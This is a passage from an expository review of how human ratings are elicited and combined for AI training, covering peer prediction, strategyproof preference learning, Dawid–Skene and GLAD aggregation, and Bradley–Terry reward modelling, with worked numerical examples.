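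The truth serum has done better in experiments. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise those items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. Gao and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2012 survey by John and others on questionable research practices among psychologists. Psychologists in the truth-serum group admitted to more of these practices than those in a control group. Nobody could check the admissions, but an honest researcher seems to have little reason to invent one.

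The difference may be partly because people answering an anonymous survey can't watch one another and adjust, while the Halloween players had at least 20 rounds to do so. The stakes and questions differed too, so the experiments don't show which rule is better. Results for peer prediction outside the laboratory are also mixed. In the online opinion polls of *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014), peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 survey, found no convincing evidence for peer prediction in a 2020 study that used it for long-term forecasts.

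### Paying people to compare chatbot answers

Under the classic rules, honesty earns the highest average score, but that is enough to motivate honesty only in people who value each extra point equally. If an employer pays a bonus for scores above a cutoff, workers have a reason to care about their chance of a high score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule called the peer truth serum, which gives more points for matching on a rare answer. In the example of harmful comments, it would give 1/0.8 = 1.25 points for a match on "fine" and 1/0.2 = 5 for a match on "harmful". An honest rater averages 0.68 × 1.25 + 0.08 × 5 = 1.25 points, and one who always says "harmful" averages only 1. But the rater who always says "harmful" scores 5 on 20% of comments, while the honest rater does so on only 8%, and so earns fewer bonuses if only 5-point scores qualify.

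Their solution is a stricter requirement on the payment rule, called stochastically dominant truthfulness, under which an honest rater must have at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching every possible score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever the bonus scheme. If a rule gives honesty the highest average score, and its scores have a maximum and a minimum, an employer can meet the requirement by using each rater's score to set their chance of winning a single prize. The drawback is that luck then plays a large part. In the harmful-comments example, a multi-task score of −1 would give no chance of the prize and a score of 1 would make it certain. The honest rater, who averages 0.08, would win 54% of the time, and the one who never reads the comments would win 50%.

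Splitting the items into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the role of luck. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose a more sensitive rule that fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater says "fine" too often, the system changes some of those answers at random before scoring them, so overusing the popular answer brings no benefit. The rule assumes that a partner is more likely to hold an answer when the rater holds it. The guarantee fails when there are more than two answers. It also covers only a rater whose partner is honest, so it doesn't address group behaviour like that in the Halloween game.

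In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves rather than with one another, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different chatbot answers. In their model, a rater either considers a pair of answers carefully or picks one at random. Suppose an employer shows some pairs twice, and raters always make the same choice when they are careful. A rater who is careful 80% of the time will repeat their choice on 82% of these pairs, and one who is careful half the time will do so on 62.5%. With enough repeated pairs, the employer can tell the two raters apart without deciding which answer was better.

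Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of basing pay on such checks. One pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the score. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could observe the raters' care directly, but the gap shrinks as the employer checks more answers. If it checks four times as many, the gap falls to about a quarter under steadily rising pay and to slightly less than half under a threshold bonus. They prove that no contract shrinks the gap faster than steadily rising pay.

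The model covers only one kind of bad work, random clicking. Paying for self-consistency protects raters with unusual tastes, but it also rewards those who use a simple shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will be perfectly consistent and collect the full bonus.

### Raters who care about the result

So far, the raters have wanted points or money. A rater might instead want to change how the chatbot behaves, for example by making it more favourable to a political view. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case without payments. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

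They found that two existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one method, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by faking a strong preference about a feature that none of the raters care about.

Making a method strategyproof can leave the raters worse off as a group. A method that always follows the same rater is strategyproof, because that rater has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. But if the other raters get nothing from that rater's favourite answer, a group of $k$ people may get only $1/k$ of the benefit it could have had. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than this. With the forty contractors Ouyang and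 colleagues employed, the guarantee would be at most a fortieth of the best possible result. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would do much better.

The researchers get around the limit by using medians. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's bluntness set at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5.6, but if the last rater claims to want 20, the average rises to 8, which is what that rater wanted. The median is 5 either way. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the median is uncertain from the data. A rater can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater judges more examples.

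This guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's score for an answer must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and raters' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently, such as by making answers blunter without making them shorter. Even when everyone is honest, a median can differ from what is best for the group on average. In the bluntness example, the median doesn't depend on how far the fifth rater is from the others, so that rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

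## How are many unreliable labels combined into one?

Honest raters still make mistakes, and the simplest remedy is to go with whatever most of them said. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, trace the mathematics of this to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first theorem about it in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers. If every rater is right with the same probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

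$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For raters who are right 70% of the time, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%. Five such raters reach 83.7%, eleven reach 92.2% and 25 reach about 98%.

The theorem assumes that raters do better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of 25 only 15%. It also assumes that there is a correct answer. If there isn't one, as when raters choose between two good photographs of a microphone, extra raters only give a more precise measure of which is more popular.

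Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a set are misleading, such as wolves that look like dogs. Each rater gets 30% of those right and 80% of the others, which is still 70% overall. The majority of three is now right on 76.0% of the pictures and the majority of five on 78.6%, and accuracy approaches 80% with very large groups. But on the misleading pictures, adding raters lowers accuracy, from 30% for one rater to 21.6% for the majority of three and 16.3% for the majority of five.

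*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a very large group can find the right answer even when its members' votes are correlated. This requires a suitable voting rule, and the average covariance between voters (how far their votes move together) must become small as the group grows. Raters who each copy from a few friends can meet this condition, because almost all pairs of raters remain unconnected. The condition fails when the same misleading item fools all the raters, because adding more raters doesn't reduce the correlation between any two of them.

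### Giving better raters more weight

Majority voting counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says that a picture shows a wolf, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say it shows a dog. If it is a wolf, the chance of getting these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is a dog, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If wolves and dogs were equally likely beforehand, "wolf" is four times as likely as "dog", so the lone rater has an 80% chance of being right.

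In general, a vote from a rater with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote deserves a weight of

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With natural logarithms, the 90% rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% rater's vote has a weight of 0.41, so outvoting the 90% rater takes six of the 60% raters. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their "dog" is evidence for "wolf". If one answer is more common, its log-odds are added to the sum. When only one picture in ten shows a wolf, the lone rater in the example has a 31% chance of being right, not 80%.

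To use these weights, a researcher has to know how accurate each rater is. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues measured this with gold labels in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for ten labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. All 21,690 labels cost about $26.

The workers' combined labels were accurate even without weights. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten matched the gold label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time on parts of the same data. In another task, workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used. Their consensus differed from the gold label on one passage out of 177, and the gold label for that passage was wrong.

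Snow and colleagues also had workers rate the emotions in 100 news headlines. On average, it took four workers to agree with the experts as well as another expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, but even ten weren't enough for fear. The standard was fairly low, since one expert's ratings correlated at only about 0.6 with the average of the other experts' ratings.

To weight the votes, the researchers estimated each worker's error rates on some of the gold-labelled items and applied them to the rest. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task of judging which of two events happened first.

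### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Often there are no gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with medical records, where doctors can disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. A researcher could work out each rater's accuracy from the true answers, or the likely answers from the raters' accuracies, but has neither. Dawid and Skene start from a rough guess and alternate between the two calculations.

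Their model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer to items of each true category. Write $\theta_j(t,k)$ for the probability that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, and $\pi_t$ for the share of items whose true category is $t$. In the first step, called expectation, the algorithm calculates how probable each category is for each item. If rater $j$ gave item $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, then

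$$P(t \mid \text{labels of item } i) \propto \pi_t \prod_j \theta_j(t, y_{ij})$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example, restated here with wolves and dogs. Wolves make up 20% of the pictures. The first rater says "wolf" for 75% of wolves and 40% of dogs, the second for 65% and 30%, and the third for 90% and 20%. For one picture, the first two say "wolf" and the third says "dog". Multiplying each animal's share of the pictures by the probabilities of these three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for "wolf" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for "dog". Dividing each product by their sum gives "wolf" a probability of 11%, although it won the vote.

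The second step, maximisation, re-estimates the confusion matrices by counting. This picture counts as 0.11 of a wolf and 0.89 of a dog in each rater's table. The new share of wolves is the average of the wolf probabilities over all pictures. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

A small example shows how this can identify a good rater. It keeps the arithmetic short by assuming that each rater has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix and that the two answers are equally common. Raters A, B and C label 100 pictures. All three agree on 34. A is outvoted on 18, B on 24 and C on 24.

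The algorithm starts by treating the majority as correct. A was in the majority on 82 pictures, and B and C on 76 each. When A disagrees with B and C, the odds for A's answer are 0.82/0.18 = 4.56, against (0.76/0.24)² = 10.03 for the answer that B and C share. A therefore has a 4.56/(4.56 + 10.03) = 31% chance of being right. The algorithm then recalculates the accuracies, giving A 31% credit instead of zero for each of the 18 pictures on which A was alone.

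| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

In the sixth round, A's answer becomes the more likely one on the pictures where the others outvote A. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and the accuracies here take hundreds more rounds to settle at 90% and 60%.

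The final figures are correct because the counts are exactly what independent raters with those accuracies would produce on average. These figures can be inferred from how often each pair of raters agrees. A agrees with B on 58 pictures and with C on 58, but B and C agree on only 52, barely more than expected by chance.

A full confusion matrix can also correct for bias, because unlike a simple accuracy weight, it can distinguish raters who are biased but informative from raters whose labels carry no information. Someone who says "wolf" too readily may often be wrong, but their "dog" labels are very informative. A rater who says "wolf" 90% of the time whatever the picture shows has no effect on the result, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out.

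Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label which dictionary sense a word had in each sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 crowdworkers, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each. For 42 of the words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with more than 99% probability. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from trained students.

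The model estimates those probabilities by assuming that raters make their errors independently. Twenty-five matching votes would therefore bring its estimate close to certainty even if the same confusing definition had misled all 25 raters. The model also assumes that every sentence has one correct sense. In a large group of sentences with the verb "meet", the students chose the sense of meeting a need, while most crowdworkers chose the sense of satisfying a condition. The dictionary's next version dropped the second sense, so the disagreement may have been about a distinction that was never clear.

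### How the Dawid–Skene model fails

Suppose that C, in the run above, had copied every answer from B, so that the two always formed the majority. The algorithm would start by estimating that B and C are right 100% of the time and A 58%. Those estimates would never change, because A's vote can't outweigh the votes of raters the algorithm treats as never wrong. In fact, A is right 90% of the time, and B and C only 60%. A milder version of this error occurs when raters share a shortcut or misread the instructions in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter add that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many raters deliberately answer wrongly.

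Raters who label only a few items cause a different problem. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the standard algorithm often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Someone who has seen two dogs and called both "dog" gets a 0% chance of calling a dog "wolf". If that person then labels another animal "wolf", the formula above rules out "dog", whatever labels the other raters gave.

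The remedy is to add imaginary earlier labels for each rater. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds roughly eight for each category, 60% of them correct. If a rater has seen two dogs and labelled both correctly, the rater's estimated accuracy on dogs is then (4.8 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 68%, not 100%. A more elaborate version of the model estimates how raters behave in general and moves each rater's estimates towards that, which helps most with raters who have labelled few items.

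### Some items are harder than others

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that all items in a category are equally difficult. In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced a model called GLAD that estimates difficulty as well. The probability that rater $i$ labels image $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's skill and $\beta_j$ is how easy the image is. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_j$ is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. Negative skill means that the rater tends to give the wrong answer.

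The researchers tested this in a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good raters were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, and both were always right on the easy ones. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which is probably the wrong way round. With that many good raters, majority vote would almost never be wrong, while 25 bad raters for each good one would produce an error of about 11.2%.

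Twenty crowdworkers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "not genuine" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

In GLAD, a hard image can reduce a skilled rater to guessing but can't make that rater more likely to be wrong than right. This assumption is reasonable for a blurred photograph but not for a photograph of a wolf that most people confidently mistake for a dog, so GLAD doesn't protect against errors of that kind.

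No single method does best on all real data. *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) compares six methods on six sets of crowdsourced labels. Three of the sets record whether documents were relevant to a search. On two of these, majority vote did much worse than a Dawid–Skene-type algorithm. On the third, and on one of three sets from Snow and colleagues' study, majority vote did best. The researchers also calculated weights from the raters' true accuracies, which should have been hard to beat. On one set, these weights did worse than some methods that had to estimate accuracy, which suggests that a single accuracy figure didn't describe those raters well.

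### More raters per item, or more items?

Someone who can afford 1,000 labels could buy one for each of 1,000 items, or buy five for each of 200 items and take the majority answer. If the raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the first plan yields about 700 correct labels and 300 wrong ones, and the second about 167 correct and 33 wrong. The second plan is usually better for a test set, where each wrong label counts against a system that got the item right. The first may be better for training, because a model that learns from many examples can average out some random mistakes.

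Snow and colleagues' results give some support to using few labels per item. They trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines, using either one expert's ratings or a single worker's rating for each headline. On five of the seven scales, the program trained on workers' ratings did better on average. The researchers suggest that one expert's habits affect every headline, whereas several workers' habits partly cancel out. Both programs did poorly, and their average correlations with the experts' ratings were below 0.15. The test also used the same 100 headlines throughout, so it didn't compare labelling more headlines with collecting more ratings for each one.

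Methods that estimate raters' accuracy need different raters to label the same items. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their method's error falls exponentially with the number of raters per item, if items are assigned at random and raters are informative on average. Their estimate of each rater's reliability also improves as that rater labels more items, so a few hundred people who label five items each are harder to use than a few dozen who label a hundred each.

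The same budget covers more items if the number of raters depends on the item. If two raters agree, a third can't change the majority. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, so asking a third only when they disagree takes an average of 2.42 labels per item and is as accurate as always asking three. GLAD allows a similar saving because it shows which items are still uncertain.

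Asking the same language model for another label adds less than asking another rater. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that changing the prompt's wording or the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend dividing the labelling budget among several prompts, several models and repeated runs.

They also warn that high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Suppose a model labels equal numbers of texts from two companies as optimistic or not. If it wrongly marks 10% of one company's texts as optimistic and makes no mistakes on the other's, it is 95% accurate, but the first company's share of optimistic texts will look ten percentage points higher than it is.

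### Weighting the votes on chatbot answers

Developers who train language models on preferences usually reduce several raters' votes to one chosen answer. A 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote. In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, proposed a way to avoid this, called reliability-guided preference optimisation. They treat each comparison as a separate question with three possible answers: the first chatbot answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. (Combining comparisons into one ranking of many items needs a different tool, such as the Bradley–Terry model.)

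The method first runs the Dawid–Skene algorithm on all the votes and discards the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight in training. To calculate the weight, it finds the share $P$ of the votes for each answer, leaving out ties and counting reliable raters more. It then measures how one-sided the vote was:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

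This value, $s$, is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The training weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(s) + 1)$ at the standard setting. With four equally reliable raters, a 4–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. The most disputed comparisons therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones at this setting, although Huang and colleagues write that they get a minimal weight.

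Discarding ties makes a bigger difference. The researchers used two collections of human judgements: MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and a part of HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. Under simple voting, about 12% of the comparisons in each were ties. The Dawid–Skene step raised this to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, so the models trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons than under simple voting. The smaller training set accounts for nearly all of the reduction in training time that the researchers report for MultiPref.

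They added the method to DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO, and used each to train two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On two benchmarks, where a language model compares the answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, the method improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, the Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The four scores that didn't improve fell by about one point or less.

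The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. SimPO on HelpSteer2 had cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. The new method raised it to 26.1%, still below the score before training.

The smaller gains are hard to interpret. When the researchers varied the setting that controls the weights, the Arena-Hard score moved between 44.3% and 46.6%, a spread equal to most of the gain over ordinary DPO. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the Dawid–Skene step. Without it, the weighted method scored 42.5%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Removing labels that raters had marked as unsure gave 45.2%. Huang and colleagues don't report results for discarding the comparisons with the closest votes, so it isn't clear how much the estimates of individual reliability contribute.

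Some of those reliability estimates are doubtful. In MultiPref, the raters with the lowest scores were mostly people who had labelled very few comparisons, and the Dawid–Skene model is weak for such raters, as described above. The score is also the average of a rater's accuracy on the three possible answers, so someone who always picks the better answer but never declares a tie can score at most two-thirds.

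The published HelpSteer2 data don't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a comparison as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six. The resulting reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and ratings were consistently higher in some positions than in others. They take this as evidence that the positions carry useful information, but acknowledge that the positions may add noise. The differences could also come from the way the dataset's creators ordered the ratings. If each position mixes ratings from many people, the method can't separate careful raters from careless ones.

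The method also assumes that each comparison has a true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not an objectively correct answer, but the calculation still treats it as correct. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that mostly prefers long ones will get a low reliability score, even if they read every answer carefully and never click by mistake.

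## How are pairwise choices turned into one ranking?

Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene model settle one question at a time, such as whether picture A fits a query better than picture B. To rank 50 pictures, a search engine has to combine answers about many pairs, most of them seen by few raters. The usual method gives each picture a score. It looks for the scores that best explain all the choices together, instead of asking raters for scores directly.

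### Why designers ask for comparisons

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, tested both approaches with six Microsoft employees, who judged web pages for 51 search queries. The employees either graded pages one at a time, on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", or picked the better of two pages, with no option for a tie. When one rater picked a page over another, a second rater agreed 75% to 77% of the time. The researchers also inferred preferences from the grades, choosing at random when two pages had the same grade. Agreement on these inferred preferences was 66% to 67%.

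The size of the gap between direct comparisons and grades depends partly on the coin tosses used for tied pairs. Direct comparisons kept their advantage if raters would have agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs, but grades did better if raters would have agreed on more than 80%. Raters agreed on only about three-quarters of pairs overall, and pages with the same grade are presumably harder to separate, so 80% agreement on tied pairs seems unlikely.

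People use the same grading scale differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. When one of the six raters called a page "Good", another was more likely to call it "Fair" (35%) than "Good" (29%). In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%.

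Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. Raters had less to read because the winning page stayed on the screen for the next comparison. Even when a page was new to them, they took only 3.89 seconds.

Scores and comparisons can also produce different preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and the two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs. Most of these pairs were tied under one method but not the other, and the preference reversed for 14%. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so ordinary disagreement between raters may explain much of this. But when the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, its scores and comparisons still differed for 58% of pairs, and the preference reversed for 9%.

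Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that such conflicts are most common when the answers are similar. When six models of very different ability wrote the answers, GPT-5-Chat gave its preferred answer the higher score in 78% of pairs. When a single model wrote all six, this fell to 42%, probably in part because similar answers often get the same score.

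Bansal and colleagues also found that whether people score or compare answers can change which system looks better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. Comparisons are quicker and raters agree on them more often, but they aren't necessarily a more accurate record of what people want.

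### A noisy inner scale

Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may choose differently. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that each sample has a typical place on a person's inner scale of quality, but that the impression it makes varies around that place. Recent data fit this idea. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

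Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the typical places of two items, and let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the random variation on one occasion. The rater picks A if $s_A + \varepsilon_A$ is greater than $s_B + \varepsilon_B$. Rearranging gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < s_A - s_B)$$

The chance of choosing A therefore depends on the gap between the two scores. To calculate it, a researcher has to assume a shape for the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, follows if the difference in noise has a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has slightly heavier tails. The probability is then

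$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. The odds that A wins are $e^{s_A - s_B}$, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in three of four. The odds are 3 to 1 both times, so each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2 ln 3 = ln 9, so the odds are 9 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's simplest version, which assumes equal and independent noise for every item, predicts 91%. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, chose Bradley–Terry because it is easier to compute and performs very similarly to Thurstone's model.

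### Finding the scores

With many items, the observed results rarely fit together so neatly. The standard approach is to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$, these scores maximise the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

For A and B in the example, this part of the sum is $3 \log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the gap. It is highest when $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, the observed share of wins. In general, the best scores predict exactly as many wins for each item as it had.

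This is the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each comparison becomes a row of data with a column for every item, containing 1 for the item listed first, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The outcome is whether the first item won, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. The regression has no intercept, which would give an advantage to whichever item came first. A researcher who suspects that raters favour the left-hand answer can add an intercept to measure that bias.

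Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, so researchers usually fix one score at zero or make the scores sum to zero. An unbeaten item causes a more serious problem. If A wins all four of its comparisons with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. The same happens when no item in one group has ever lost to an item in another.

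Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add an imaginary item that has beaten every real item once and lost to it once. If these imaginary results count as much as real ones, and A has won all four of its comparisons with B, A's estimated chance of beating B is 88%, not 100%. The imaginary item also links items that nobody has compared. In Picture This, Bennett and colleagues similarly used a virtual "neutral" picture, which beat every candidate when a player chose "no good image" and lost to any picture a player chose as best.

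### Choosing from several items, and ties

Picture This shows up to nine pictures at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same formula to a choice from a set:

$$P(A \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sum covers every item on the screen, including A. In the example, the values of $e^s$ for A, B and C are in the ratio 9:3:1, so a rater who sees all three picks A with probability 9/13, or 69%. For a full ranking, the model treats the rater as choosing the best item, then the best of those left, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 9/13 × 3/4 = 52%.

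Splitting a click on one of nine pictures into eight pairwise preferences is convenient, but treating those preferences as independent exaggerates the evidence. If the pictures are equally good, each has a 1 in 9 chance of being picked, but only a 1 in 256 chance of winning eight independent comparisons. The preferences aren't independent because they all depend on the same impression of the winning picture.

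The formula also assumes that adding an item doesn't change the odds between the others. Suppose half of the raters shown the query "jaguar" want the cat and half want the car. With one picture of each, each gets half the clicks. If the game adds a second, almost identical picture of the cat, the formula predicts a third of the clicks for each picture. But the raters who want the car would still choose it, so it would still get half the clicks, and the two cat pictures would share the rest.

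The standard Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. Carterette and colleagues didn't allow ties, so that raters couldn't avoid hard decisions. But when Xie, Mao and colleagues had ten people judge pairs of pictures for *Preference-based Evaluation Metrics for Web Image Search* (2020), the five who could declare a tie worked faster and agreed with one another more often than the five who couldn't.

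*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) mentions several extensions, including Rao and Kupper's from 1967, which adds a threshold $t$. Raters call a tie when their impressions of the two items differ by less than $t$, so the chance that they call A better is $\sigma(s_A - s_B - t)$. If A's score is ln 3 higher than B's and the threshold is 0.5, they prefer A 65% of the time, prefer B 17% and call a tie 19%.

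People may have very different thresholds for calling a tie. When two answers are equally good, a rater with a threshold of 0.1 calls a tie 5% of the time, and one with a threshold of 1 does so 46% of the time. These two raters will often disagree even though neither prefers either answer. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice.

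Additional thresholds can separate "slightly better" from "much better". Developers have often set the size of these steps by hand. For Llama 2, for example, Meta tried requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the thresholds from the data. Its models predicted the strength of a preference to within one step about 85% of the time, but they use one set of thresholds for all raters.

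### The same formula inside a reward model

Let $r(x, y)$ be a reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the usual training loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This loss is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, so minimizing it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a fixed set of pictures, a researcher estimates a separate score for each one. Training a reward model instead adjusts the weights of a neural network that calculates the score from the text, so the model can score answers that no rater has seen. DPO uses the same loss, with its implicit score in place of $r$.

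As with DPO, training pushes hardest on pairs that the network ranks the wrong way round. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and the push on the gap is 0.12. If it scores 2 points lower, the push is 0.88. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training because they have no winner to put into the formula. This removed 47% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons.

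The loss doesn't record who made each choice. If 75% of choices favour one answer, the score gap is the same whether every rater prefers it three times out of four or three-quarters of raters always prefer it. Thurstone thought it safe to pool people's choices only if the group is "not split in some curious way with prejudices". *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* nevertheless applied the simplest version of his model to a group's choices between nationalities, where such a split seems likely.

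The Bradley–Terry formula also treats every near-even split as a sign that two items are nearly equal. Thurstone's full equation allows another explanation:

$$s_A - s_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\,\tau_A \tau_B}$$

Here $x_{AB}$ is the point on the bell curve that matches the share of choices for A, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the spreads of raters' impressions of each item, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the impressions of A and B. When the impressions are uncorrelated and 75% of choices are for A, the gap is 0.95 if both spreads are 1 and 1.91 if both are 2. Suppose raters who can't follow a mathematical proof compare a correct one with a subtly wrong one, and their choices split almost evenly. A reward model trained on those choices will give the two proofs about the same score.

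Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't show how scores for different prompts relate. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a poem with a score of 3 isn't necessarily better than a proof with a score of 1.

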